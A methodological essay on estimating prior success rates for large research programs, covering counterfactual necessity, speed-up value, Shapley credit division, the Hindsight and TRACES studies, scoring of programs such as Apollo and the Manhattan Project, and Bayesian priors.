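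The NIH and energy studies measured output differently, so we can't compare their percentages directly. But the contrast makes sense if the main difference is whether rejected applicants could find other funding. An established medical scientist usually has other funders to try, while a new firm with an untested technology may have none. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found larger effects among more financially constrained firms.

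A newer Swiss study fits this explanation. *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (Heyard and Hottenrott, 2020) examined 20,476 grant applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation from 2005 to 2019. It paired each winner with an unsuccessful applicant who had a similar evaluation score and a similar estimated chance of winning. For three years, winners published about one more article a year than their matches. The foundation provides by far the largest share of outside research money at Swiss universities, so its rejected applicants probably had fewer alternatives than the NIH's did.

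Results from elsewhere vary. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that British award winners had no significant advantage over unsuccessful applicants in publications or citations, although the winners had much higher research income afterwards. Among small European firms, Santoleri et al. found sizeable effects from research grants but none from a quality stamp that came without money. This suggests the grants helped by paying for work rather than by advertising the winners.

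Near-miss studies measure a grant's effect on one applicant, which may differ from its effect on progress on the problem. In a race between two equal teams, the funded team might publish first and the other might then give up. The comparison would attribute a whole discovery to the grant, even though the other team would have made it a few months later. The studies also describe applicants close to the cutoff, so they provide little evidence about a proposal that every reviewer ranked first.

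### Why single large programs seldom have a control group

A large program such as the Human Genome Project is often the only one of its kind, so there are no similar unfunded programs to compare it with. It may also change its field so much that no part of the field can serve as a comparison, for example by hiring the best candidates, releasing data that competitors use, or persuading other funders to stay away. A similar field from another decade is an imperfect comparison because it would have had different tools.

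Buehler, Daley and Demes (2024), in *Assessing the impacts of convening experts*, show how difficult it is to make up for the lack of a natural comparison group. They evaluated a Canadian program that had brought cosmologists and physicists together since the mid-1980s. They knew of no comparable network, so they drew a comparison group from the 26,177 authors who appeared on papers by the program's 93 researchers. They matched each researcher with the author whose career was most similar in starting date, number of publications and number of co-authors. The program's researchers worked together more than the matched group did, and other scientists cited their papers more often.

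The higher citations are weak evidence of impact. The program selected outstanding people, who may have been more able than comparison authors with equally many papers. The matching also used career totals, which include the years in the program. If the program helped members publish more, they were matched with people who were more productive to begin with, which could hide part of the benefit. Every comparison author had also written with a member, so some may have benefited from the program themselves. About 15% of the publications in the analysis belonged to both groups.

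For most large programs, a scorer will have to use dated documents to work out what would have happened otherwise. These can show who else was working on the problem when the funder committed the money, how far they had got, and which of them later relied on the program's results. Independent experts can then estimate the chance that the result would never have come without the program, and when it would have come if it did. They can give this as a range of dates, since the evidence is too uncertain to support a single one.

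### The chance that the program was necessary

In the invented example, 40 of the 100 problems with programs were solved, compared with 30 of the 100 without. A funder choosing a new program needs the difference of 10 percentage points. A historian studying one of the 40 solved problems instead needs the chance that it would have stayed unsolved without its program.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of Causation*, called this the probability of necessity. It is the chance that a success would not have occurred without the program, given that both occurred. Under two assumptions, we can calculate it from the two success rates:

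probability of necessity = (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 25%.

If 40 of 100 problems with research programs were solved, and 30 of 100 problems without them were, two assumptions let us estimate how many of the 40 successes would have happened anyway. The first is that programs went to problems as if at random, so the 100 problems with programs would otherwise have been solved at the same rate as the 100 without. The second is that no program prevented a solution. On these assumptions, 30 of the 40 successes would have happened anyway, and the programs were necessary for the other 10.

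The second assumption is needed because the 10 points are a net figure. If programs prevented some solutions, they must have caused more than 10 others.

| Solutions prevented by programs | Solutions that needed a program | Would have come anyway | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 4 | 14 | 26 | 35% |
| 30 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

All three rows fit the same record of 40 and 30. In the last row, the programs solved 40 problems that nobody else would have solved and blocked solutions to 30 others, which is far-fetched but consistent with the success rates. Jin Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation: Bounds and identification*, derived the limits for the general case. If *p* is the success rate with a program and *q* the rate without one, and programs went to problems as if at random, the probability of necessity is at least (*p* − *q*)/*p*, or zero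 if that is negative, and at most (1 − *q*)/*p*, or 100% if that is larger. Here the limits are 25% and 100%.

To narrow this range, a scorer could look for projects that closed when a program began and judge how promising they were. If there were few and none was close to a solution, the true figure is probably near 25%.

The estimate could be too high or too low if assignment wasn't random, since founders may have chosen unusually easy or hard problems. If researchers would have solved 36 of the 100 problems without the programs, the probability of necessity would be 10%, still assuming that no program prevented a solution. If they would have solved only 20, it would be 50%. Chance adds more uncertainty, since the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. The estimate of 25% could therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly 60%.

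A program can do good work and still have a low probability of necessity. For example, if two teams would each have succeeded alone, neither was necessary. How to divide the credit between them is a separate problem.

### What a speed-up is worth

The 30 problems solved without a program include only those solved by the deadline. Researchers might have solved many of the other 70 a few years later. For any they would have solved later, a program's contribution is a speed-up, the time by which it brought the result forward.

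*Energy Research at DOE*, a 2001 review by a committee of the US National Research Council, covered 22 years of research at the Department of Energy. The committee seldom had direct evidence of when industry would have introduced a technology without the department, so it generally assumed that industry would have done so five years later and credited the department with the benefits of having the technology earlier. It estimated the economic benefits of the energy efficiency programs at about $30 billion, compared with about $7 billion in research spending.

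Assuming the same five-year delay for every technology stops program managers from choosing a convenient delay for each one. But the estimated benefits are then only as reliable as the five-year assumption. Suppose, hypothetically, that a technology's annual savings rise by $100 million each year until they level off at $1 billion. Over the long run, each year by which the program speeds up the technology adds $1 billion in savings, so the program gets credit for $2 billion if the assumed delay is two years, $5 billion if it is five, and $10 billion if it is ten.

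If the committee's estimate scaled in the same way, a two-year delay would have reduced the $30 billion to $12 billion, and the benefits would have matched the spending at a delay of about 14 months. The conclusion that efficiency research paid for itself therefore seems fairly robust, but the exact return depends on the assumed delay. Evaluators who have to assume a delay should report the break-even point.

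When a result is useful only if it arrives before some event, the value of a speed-up depends on when the event occurs. Suppose a solution would come in year 12 without a program and in year 8 with it. The need for it will arise at some unknown time between years 5 and 15, with every moment in that period equally likely. The solution is in time if the need arises later, so the chance is

(15 − year of solution) / 10.

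This gives a 30% chance of being in time if the solution arrives in year 12 and a 70% chance if it arrives in year 8. The four-year speed-up therefore adds 40 percentage points, even though somebody would certainly have found the solution anyway. A scorer who considered only whether the solution would eventually have been found would give the program no credit.

The same four years can be worth much less at other times.

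| Year without the program | Year with the program | Chance of being in time without it | Chance with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 12 | 8 | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| 17 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 20 | 16 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

A forecaster can combine the timing with the chance that the result would never have come. If that chance was 25%, and the solution would otherwise have come in year 12, the chance of having it in time without the program falls from 30% to 22.5% (0.75 × 30%). The program's gain rises to 47.5 percentage points.

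The calculation assumes that the program doesn't affect when the need arises. This may be false in alignment research, because a technique that makes AI systems easier to control can also make them more useful and speed up their development. Some researchers have raised this concern about reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the program in the example also brought the need forward by four years, to between years 1 and 11, a solution in year 8 would have a 30% chance of being in time, the same as without the program.

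### How the number of rivals changes the estimate

Suppose a program has a 20% chance of solving a problem by a deadline and each rival has a 10% chance. If the teams succeed or fail independently, and the program neither helps nor hinders the others, the number of rivals has a large effect on the chance that the problem would have been solved without the program.

| Rivals | Chance of a solution without the program | Chance with it | Difference | Probability of necessity |
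|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 20 points | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 28% | 18 points | 64% |
| 5 | 41% | 53% | 12 points | 22% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% | 2 points | 3% |

The program is equally good in every row. A funder who applied the 41% from a field with five rivals to a problem with none would expect solutions that nobody else was working on.

Merton concluded that if a funder supports only one team per problem to avoid duplication, the discovery may no longer be inevitable, at least for some time. He thought duplication was often wasteful on routine problems but could be worthwhile on fundamental ones. A history of discoveries from a period when many scientists independently chose the same problems could therefore be a poor guide to a field whose main funders coordinate their grants.

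Counting teams can also be misleading. Merton described a scientific genius as the equivalent of a considerable number of other scientists, so one exceptional rival might matter more than several ordinary ones. Real teams also share methods and mistakes. If the problem is impossible with existing tools, all twenty rivals will fail, so the 88% in the table is probably too high. But some people avoid a problem because a large program is already working on it, and they don't appear in any count of its rivals.

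A scorer can still make a rough adjustment when moving an estimate between fields. In the table, five rivals give a 41% chance of a solution without the program, which is about a 10% chance per rival. Two rivals of similar strength on a new problem would give 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The scorer should count the rivals as of the date the funder committed the money, and should check that they were trying to reach the program's original goal, because a team working on an easier version of the problem might finish first without making the program any less necessary.

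## Dividing credit among several contributors

Two teams that could each have solved a problem alone both have a probability of necessity of zero, so a scorer who adds up their contributions would conclude that nobody solved it. When a success needed both teams, removing either one would lose the whole result. Each team can therefore claim all of it, and their claims add up to two successes instead of one.

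These odd totals come from removing one contributor at a time while leaving everyone else in place. Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. If only one of them were removed, mathematicians would still have had calculus from the other. It is a mistake to treat the results of these two removals as portions of one total. To divide a total, a scorer needs a rule for credit shares, the parts of a joint result that go to each contributor.

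### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for dividing credit is the Shapley value, which comes from Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative game theory. This is the mathematics of how people can divide what they gain by working together. If the contributors join a project one at a time, each can be credited with the amount by which the project's value rises when they join. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order of joining.

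Suppose a result is worth 1 and needs a funder plus either of two teams, A or B. There are six orders.

| Order of joining | Who completes the result |
|---|---|
| Funder, A, B | A |
| Funder, B, A | B |
| A, Funder, B | Funder |
| B, Funder, A | Funder |
| A, B, Funder | Funder |
| B, A, Funder | Funder |

The funder completes the result in four of the six orders and gets 2/3 of the credit. Each team completes it in one order and gets 1/6. Removing one contributor at a time instead gives the funder 1 and each team 0. These shares happen to add up to 1, but the teams that did the research get no credit.

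For larger groups, it is easier to use a formula than to list the orders. If there are n contributors, and v(S) is the value that a group S of them would achieve without the others, then contributor i's share is the sum, over every group S that excludes i, of

[s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where s is the number of people in S. Team A changes the outcome only when it joins the funder alone, so its share is (1! × 1!) / 3!, or 1/6.

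Sempere points out that a few simple properties uniquely determine the Shapley value. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and anyone who never adds anything gets nothing. A contributor's shares for two separate results also add up to their share for both together. The order in which people joined makes no difference. In one of his examples, a government builds vaccination clinics and a charity sends parents reminders. The Shapley value prevents whichever came second from claiming all the extra vaccinations by taking the other's work as given.

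### Past credit and new grants

Sempere, who described his own enthusiasm as "on the verge of partisanship", wanted philanthropists to use Shapley values when choosing what to fund. In an example he credited to rohinmshah, two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. Together they can pay for a project worth 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. The joint project needs both donors, so each can claim all 15 units and prefers it to a separate project, even though the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who compared Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

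Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, changed the example so that Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project. Alice's money now adds 15 units there and 10 anywhere else, but her Shapley values are still 7.5 and 10, so following them would make the world worse off. In another counterexample, a donor with $5,000 has two options. The first would save three lives, but another donor is 99.9% certain to pay for it anyway. The second would save one life, and nobody else will pay for it. A simple Shapley calculation credits the donor with 1.5 lives for the first option and 1 for the second, but the donation's expected effect is 0.003 lives for the first and 1 for the second.

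A defender can repair the rule by treating commitments others have already made as fixed. But once only one donor is undecided, the Shapley value is the same as the effect of removing that donor, so a defender who makes this repair concedes the critics' point. If neither Alice nor Bob has committed, they can compare the totals of 15 and 20 and agree on the larger. The critics seem right about decisions. A funder considering a new grant should estimate what it would change, given what others have done and are likely to do. In the three-party case, a third team as good as A and B would have a Shapley value of 1/12, but paying for it would add nothing if A or B is certain to succeed.

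The Shapley value is better suited than removal to comparing past programs. If A and B both score zero under removal, a reader could conclude that neither can do the work, when each did it. Removal also understates the cost of joint successes. If four organisations each spend $5,000 and all four are needed to save one life, each can report that it saves a life for $5,000, although saving it cost $20,000 in total. An average of past Shapley values still doesn't measure how much a program raises the chance of a solution. To estimate that, the scorer has to compare similar problems with and without programs.

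Shapley values require more guesswork than removal does. Ten contributors can form 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one, and we know only what the full group achieved. The two drafts of the human genome from June 2000 involve only two contributors, but the division of credit still depends on a disputed judgment. If Celera could not have made its draft without the public project's data, as that project's leaders argued, and the project could have finished alone, the project gets all the credit for the existence of a draft. If each could have succeeded alone, they get half each.

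The shares also depend on who counts as one contributor. If a scorer treats teams A and B as a single contributor, the funder's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If the scorer instead splits the funder into a ministry and a parliament that both had to agree, their combined share rises from 2/3 to 5/6. In Sempere's vaccination example, which uses invented numbers, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations when the government counts as one contributor but only about 45,000 when it counts as ten agencies. A sensible default is to list separately each organisation that could have refused to take part, and to settle the list before calculating any shares.

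### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The list of contributions also depends on how far back the scorer looks. If every contribution was necessary, the Shapley value gives them all equal shares, so ten contributions get 10% each. If the scorer then adds 40 earlier contributions that were also necessary, the combined share of the original ten falls from 100% to 20%, even though the scorer has learned nothing new about them.

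Two American studies in the 1960s traced useful technologies back to the research behind them and reached nearly opposite conclusions. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) is the final report of the first. Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other military systems for science and technology that earlier equipment for the same job had not used. They traced these advances back to 710 "events", each a new idea and the work that tested it.

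The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) followed Hindsight's early findings, which had alarmed supporters of basic research. It traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video tape recorder.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Sample | 20 military systems, many of them successors to older ones | Magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way to study molecules by trapping them in frozen gas) |
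| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| Share of events in basic research | 9% in science of any kind, and very little in research without a practical aim | About 70% in research without a practical aim |

The time window is the obvious explanation for why Hindsight traced so few events to undirected science. Hindsight found that science aimed at a specific problem took a median of nine years to reach a weapon's design, while some results of undirected research took 20 years or more. A search that began in 1945 and ended in the 1960s would miss most of these slower results. Hindsight's final report acknowledges that undirected science has been "of immense value" over 50 years or more. If the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events.

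But the window probably explains less than half of the gap. In TRACES, about 70% of the events in undirected research and about 38% of those in research with a practical aim happened more than 20 years before the innovation. Of 100 typical events, 70 were undirected, and a 20-year window would keep about 21 of them. It would keep between 19 and 30 of the other 30, assuming that development work came no earlier than the research with a practical aim. The undirected share would fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%, still far above any figure in Hindsight.

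The choice of samples explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies' findings. Engineers who improve a missile reuse the science in the old one, but Hindsight's teams counted only what was new. Sherwin and Isenson's *Science* article *Project Hindsight* reported that only 10% of the innovations behind the newer weapons existed when engineers designed the older ones. The TRACES researchers chose new kinds of technology, which had no such predecessors. Two of their five cases, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are mainly tools for scientists, so a strong connection to basic research is unsurprising.

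The studies also stopped counting events at different points. TRACES counted none after an innovation first appeared. Hindsight continued through the development of each weapon, and 60% of the events behind the Minuteman II missile came after its development had started. Such late events are mostly engineering, so including them lowers science's share of the credit.

Hindsight's teams sorted research by the kind of work it was, while the TRACES researchers sorted it by why people had done it. A physicist's measurements of a new material, made out of curiosity, might count as technology in Hindsight and as undirected research in TRACES. Each TRACES team also sorted its own events, without the detailed written scheme that Hindsight used.

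Each study's findings favored its sponsor. The Department of Defense learned that its own money had paid for more than 85% of the new knowledge in its weapons. The foundation, which pays for basic research, learned that all five innovations originated in undirected research. This doesn't prove that anyone cheated, but the scorer should treat both studies as likely to favor their sponsors.

A scorer who wants to divide credit should fix these choices before tracing anything:

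- which results to trace and how to sample them
- the earliest and latest dates for a contribution
- what counts as one contribution
- the categories, with an example of each, and who will do the sorting.

The right window depends on the comparison. For several programs that began at about the same time, it can start when the first funder committed money, because older knowledge was available to all of them. For a comparison of basic research with engineering, the window should cover at least 50 years, and the scorer should also report the shares for a 20-year window to show readers how much the shares change.

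Neither study can be used to estimate how often research succeeds, whatever its time window. Both started with technologies that worked and traced their origins, so they left out research that led nowhere. If basic research made up 70% of the events behind five successes, a given piece of basic research could still have almost any chance of ever being useful.

### Counting a shared breakthrough once

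More than 80% of Hindsight's events were used in more than one weapon. Charging an event's full cost to every weapon that used it would count that cost more than once. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering therefore concluded that any measure of value for money must either divide the cost among the weapons or credit the event with part of each weapon's value.

Several programs in a data set can be credited with the same breakthrough. Magnetic core memory, which stored data in early computers, is probably an example. The National Academies credit SAGE, an American air-defence project of the 1950s, with pioneering it. The TRACES researchers followed the magnetic ferrites in such memory back through work on ceramics and telecommunications to crystal chemistry in 1895. A scorer whose data set included SAGE and an earlier ferrite program could easily record core memory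 as a full success for both.

Suppose a data set has 20 programs. Five worked on the same problem, and all five claim the breakthrough that solved it. The other 15 each worked on a different problem, and three solved theirs. If the scorer accepts every claim, 8 of the 20 programs count as successes, or 40%. But the programs solved only 4 of the 16 problems, or 25%.

The 40% can still be the right estimate of how often programs meet their stated goals, if each of the five promised this result and delivered it. If four of them only helped the fifth, the rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. Even if all five delivered, they aren't five independent pieces of evidence, because one lucky discovery elsewhere may have made the problem easy for everyone, so the scorer should also report the rate without them, which is 3 out of 15, or 20%. The scorer should use the 25% to estimate how likely it is that anyone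 solves the problem in time.

To avoid mixing these figures up, the scorer can keep two linked lists. The first lists each breakthrough with its date and a description specific enough to show when two programs are claiming the same breakthrough. The second has one entry for each program's part in a breakthrough, recording whether the program met its own goal, whether the result would have come without it, and its credit share. The shares for each breakthrough must add up to 1, including a share for contributors outside the data set. If the data set in the three-party case included teams A and B but not their funder, the two teams together would get 1/3 of a breakthrough. Scaling their shares up to 1 would give them credit for the funder's part.

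Large databases make it easy to count the same result more than once. *Funding the Frontier* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) connects 7 million research grants to papers, patents, clinical trials and policy documents through 1.8 billion citation links. If three grants supported a paper and a patent cites it, anyone who adds up the patents linked to each grant will count that patent three times. Giving each grant a third of the credit corrects the total but assumes that the grants contributed equally. The citation also doesn't show that the inventor needed the paper, so whoever assigns credit still has to judge what would have happened without it.

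## Turning the scores into a prior

Once a scorer has judged each program and counted each shared breakthrough only once, the base rate is the fraction of programs that succeeded. If 2 of 6 past programs met their goals, it is 33%. But six programs are a small sample, and the true success rate of programs like them could easily be 15% or 60%. A prior should reflect that uncertainty, which statisticians usually represent with a curve showing how plausible each success rate is.

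### From counts to a curve

The Beta distribution is a family of curves that show how plausible each possible success rate is, from 0 to 100%. The usual starting point is a flat curve, on which every rate is equally likely. Each success in the record then makes high rates more plausible, and each failure makes low ones more plausible. After k successes in n cases, the height of the curve at a success rate r is proportional to r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k), and the mean of the curve is

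(k + 1) / (n + 2).

The mean is also the chance that the next program succeeds, as long as it resembles the old ones. This is the general form of Laplace's rule, which Davidson applied to a record with no successes. In his report for Open Philanthropy, he explains that starting with a flat distribution is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases to the record, one success and one failure, so two successes in six become three in eight, or 37.5%.

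The curve is wide because six cases provide little evidence. Its standard deviation, which measures how far plausible rates typically lie from the mean, is about 16 percentage points. There is a 95% chance that the true rate is between 10% and 71%.

A funder considering a single grant needs only the mean of the curve, but a funder with several grants also needs its width, because if the true rate is low, it is low for all of them. At a known rate of 37.5%, the chance that five independent programs all fail is 0.625^5, or about 10%. Including the uncertainty in the curve raises that chance to 16%.

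Some statisticians prefer to start with half a success and half a failure (the Jeffreys prior). The mean for 2 of 6 would then be 2.5/7, or 36%. The choice between these two starting points matters little here, far less than the choice of scoring rule.

### Six famous programs scored four ways

The table below scores six well-known programs by four rules:

- whether the program met its original goal by the original date
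- whether the program, or a direct continuation of its work, ever met the original goal
- whether the program met the last goal it adopted
- whether the original result came, and would probably have come years later or never without the program.

A question mark means that a reasonable scorer could reverse the verdict.

| Program | Original goal, on time | Original goal, ever | Latest goal | Made the difference |
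|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manhattan Project | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Yes? |
| Fifth Generation | No? | No? | Yes? | No? |
| National Ignition Campaign | No | Yes | No | No? |
| Human Brain Project | No? | No? | Yes | No |
| Successes | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Mean of the curve | 37.5% | 62.5% | 75% | 50% |

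**Apollo** is the easiest to score. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969 (NASA, *Kennedy Giving Historic Speech to Congress*), and the crew was home four days later. The Soviet Union, the only rival, was far behind. It first tried to launch its Moon rocket, the N-1, in February 1969, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*. Its landing program effectively ended in 1974 after a series of catastrophic N-1 failures, according to Wikipedia's *Soviet crewed lunar programs*. The Soviets might have kept trying if the Americans hadn't already won, so we can't conclude that they would never have landed, but it's very unlikely that they would have done it by 1969.

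On a strict reading of the documents, the **Manhattan Project** missed its date by about two weeks. President Roosevelt approved the full program on 28 December 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*. Vannevar Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which Roosevelt had when he made the decision, gave "a good chance" that production would begin before or during the first half of 1945. Scientists exploded the first test device on 16 July 1945.

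A forecast of a good chance is only a weak commitment, and a scorer could reasonably treat the end of the war as the real deadline. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes the project's timetable that way, which is why the table counts the latest goal as met. A harsher scorer could point to informal predictions from May 1942, described by the Nuclear Museum, that six bombs might be ready by July 1944. These came before Roosevelt's approval, so they don't set the original goal. The table also ignores cost, which rose from Bush's rough estimate of $400 million to more than $2 billion.

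The case that the Manhattan Project made the difference is strong. Ord notes that all five major powers in the war attempted a bomb, which made it something of a natural experiment. According to the Department of Energy (2010), only the American effort succeeded during the war. But the project may have depended on outside help. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 if British scientists hadn't persuaded American officials in 1941 that one was practical.

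The verdicts on the next three programs rest on evidence from earlier sections. The **Human Genome Project** finished two years early if "the sequence" is taken to exclude the repetitive stretches. The project was probably decisive, because its rival Celera used the project's data and restricted access to its own. **Fifth Generation** missed its grand vision but, according to a friend of the project, met its measurable targets. The **National Ignition Campaign** ended without achieving ignition. Researchers at the same facility achieved it ten years later, but it is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed.

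The **Human Brain Project** was a European effort that ran from 2013 to 2023. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the original grant proposal, which had a modest goal, to build a shared computing infrastructure for brain research, and a grand one, "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The project's founder, Henry Markram, said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project never simulated the whole brain.

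A more generous scorer could use a 2012 statement of the goal, reproduced in the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*. The goal in that statement was to lay technical foundations for a new understanding of the brain, new treatments and brain-like computing technologies. It doesn't mention simulating a whole brain. Scoring Fifth Generation raises the same difficulty, and here too the grand goal may have helped to bring in the money. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*, that the project might not have won funding without a "ridiculously ambitious" aim.

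After hundreds of scientists signed a protest letter in 2014, the Human Brain Project narrowed its objectives. It then delivered EBRAINS, an online platform of brain data and simulation tools, and exceeded its targets on 9 of 15 performance indicators. The panel that assessed the project wrote for its funder, the European Commission, but even critics accept that the platform exists and that researchers use it. The latest goal therefore counts as met.

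### What the table can and can't tell a funder

Changing the scoring rule alone moves the mean from 37.5% to 75%. How the question marks are scored matters just as much. In the first column, a generous scorer could count the Manhattan Project, Fifth Generation and the Human Brain Project as successes, making 5 of 6 and a mean of 75%. A strict scorer could reject the Human Genome Project because of the gaps in its sequence, leaving only Apollo and a mean of 25%.

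Scoring more programs would not resolve the disagreement between the strict and generous rules. With 60 programs in the same proportions, 20 would count as successes under the strict rule and 50 under the generous one, and the means would be 34% and 82%. Each curve would be much narrower, so two scorers who disagreed about the rule would both be more confident, and their estimates would be further apart.

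None of these percentages is a base rate for ambitious research, because the six programs are on the list for being famous and well documented, which leaves out obscure failures. NASA says that only the Panama Canal in peacetime and the Manhattan Project in war were comparable in scope to Apollo, so two of the six programs are among the few largest undertakings in modern history.

Including the rival programs shows how much this selection can matter. Four of Ord's five bomb programs didn't produce a bomb during the war, and the Soviet landing program is a fifth failure. If the scorer added all five to the first column as failures, the record would be 2 successes in 11, and the mean would fall from 37.5% to 23%. Britain is a debatable failure because its scientists contributed so much to the American bomb, but leaving it out raises the mean only to 25%.

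The last column comes closest to measuring how much a program raises the chance of a solution, because it counts only successes that probably needed the program. In the invented example of 100 problems, only 10 solutions, or 10%, would have counted, assuming that no program prevented one. The 50% in the table is five times as high, probably largely because the cases are famous ones and historians tend to remember programs that made a difference.

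### Half-successes and doubtful verdicts

Scoring an awkward case as half a success is sometimes reasonable. But doing this for every awkward case mixes up programs that everybody agrees delivered half of what they promised with programs that either met their goal or missed it, where the scorer can't tell which.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten programs include 2 full successes, 4 awkward cases and 4 failures. If each awkward case counts as half a success and half a failure, the totals are 4 successes and 6 failures. The mean is (4 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 41.7%, and the standard deviation is about 14 percentage points.

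If they are doubtful verdicts, each with a 50% chance of being a success, the number of real successes could be anywhere from 2 to 6. The scorer calculates a curve for each possible number and averages them, giving the most weight to 4 successes, the most likely number.

| Real successes | Chance of that number | Mean of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/16 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 4/16 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 6/16 | 41.7% |
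| 5 | 4/16 | 50.0% |
| 6 | 1/16 | 58.3% |

The average is again 41.7%, but the standard deviation rises to about 0.16 because the scorer is now unsure about the past as well as the future. The 0.16 figure assumes that the four doubts are independent, but many doubts about research programs depend on a shared issue, such as whether a late result counts. If all four do, then either all four doubtful cases are successes or none is, and the standard deviation rises to 0.21 while the mean stays at 41.7%.

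With doubtful verdicts, 41.7% is the chance that the next program meets its goal, but with half-successes, it is roughly the share of its goal that an average program delivers. A director who has promised a board the full result should count a known half-success as a failure, which leaves 2 successes in 10 programs and a mean of 25%.

The same method applies to the first column of the six-program table, where only the verdicts on Apollo and the National Ignition Campaign are firm. If the scorer treated the other four as coin tosses, the mean would be 50% and the standard deviation 0.20. Even odds are too generous to some of these programs, so a scorer with a view on each could use separate probabilities, such as a 60% chance that the Manhattan Project was on time in any sense its funder cared about and a 20% chance that the Human Brain Project was.

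### Correcting for false claims of success

The score for a single program may be too high or too low, but programs that report on themselves mostly overstate their success. A scorer who knows roughly how often failed programs claim success can correct for this.

Suppose 60 of 100 hypothetical programs claim to have succeeded. Every real success makes the claim, and so do 40% of the failures. If the true success rate is r, then

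0.60 = r + 0.40 × (1 − r), so r = (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 33%.

About 33 programs succeeded, and 27 of the 67 that failed were reported as successes. Epidemiologists make the same correction when a medical test gives false positives. A scorer who skipped the correction and entered all 60 claims in the Beta formula as successes would get a mean of 60%, which is too high, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points.

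The corrected rate depends heavily on how often failed programs claim success. If 30% of them do, the true rate is 43%, and if 50% do, it is 20%. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 programs, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points on the uncorrected 60% but about 16 on the corrected 33%, even if the scorer knows exactly that 40% of failed programs claim success.

Evidence about false claims doesn't transfer easily from one field to another. Kurzweil claimed an 86% success rate for his predictions, and Armstrong's first group of volunteers found 42%. If we ignore that they divided the text differently, Kurzweil would have had to count about three quarters of his failed predictions as correct. If failed research programs made false claims that often, more than 60 of the 100 would claim success even if none had succeeded, and the formula would give a negative rate, which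 would mean that the assumed share of false claims is wrong for these programs.

Checking a sample of the claims is usually better. If independent judges examine 18 of the 60 and confirm 10, then about 56% of the claims are true, which puts the success rate at about 33% (56% of 60%). This method doesn't require knowing how often failed programs claim success. It assumes that real successes rarely go unclaimed, which seems safe for programs that depend on public money.

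### Past programs that are only partly relevant

A funder considering a small research team may think that the programs that built Moon rockets and atomic bombs are barely relevant. Leaving them out discards any useful evidence they provide, but counting them fully assumes they are the same kind of program as the team's. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) describes a compromise called the power prior, which the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. The analyst chooses a weight between 0 and 1 and raises the likelihood of the old data (their probability at each possible success rate) to that power. A weight of 0 discards the old data, and a weight of 1 counts them as fully as new data.

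For successes and failures, this simply means counting each past program as a fraction of a case. With a weight w and a flat start, the mean is

(1 + w × k) / (2 + w × n).

At a weight of 0.25, the 2 successes in 6 cases count as 0.5 successes in 1.5 cases. The mean is 1.5/3.5, or 43%.

| Weight on the old programs | Mean for 2 of 6 | Mean for 5 of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 70% |
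| 0.25 | 43% | 64% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Discounting pulls both estimates towards the starting point, so the choice of scoring rule matters less. Discounting also widens the curve. For 2 of 6, the standard deviation rises from 0.16 at full weight to 0.23 at a weight of 0.25.

The table also shows that discounting a poor record raises the estimate, because the flat start has a mean of 50%. A funder who decided that the old programs were irrelevant would become more optimistic about the new one, which is odd when the goal is beyond current methods. A scorer can start lower, as Davidson did for AGI. Starting from half an imaginary success and two imaginary failures gives a mean of 20% before any data. The 2 of 6 then give 29% at full weight and 25% at a weight of 0.25, so discounting the record keeps the estimate closer to a more sensible starting value.

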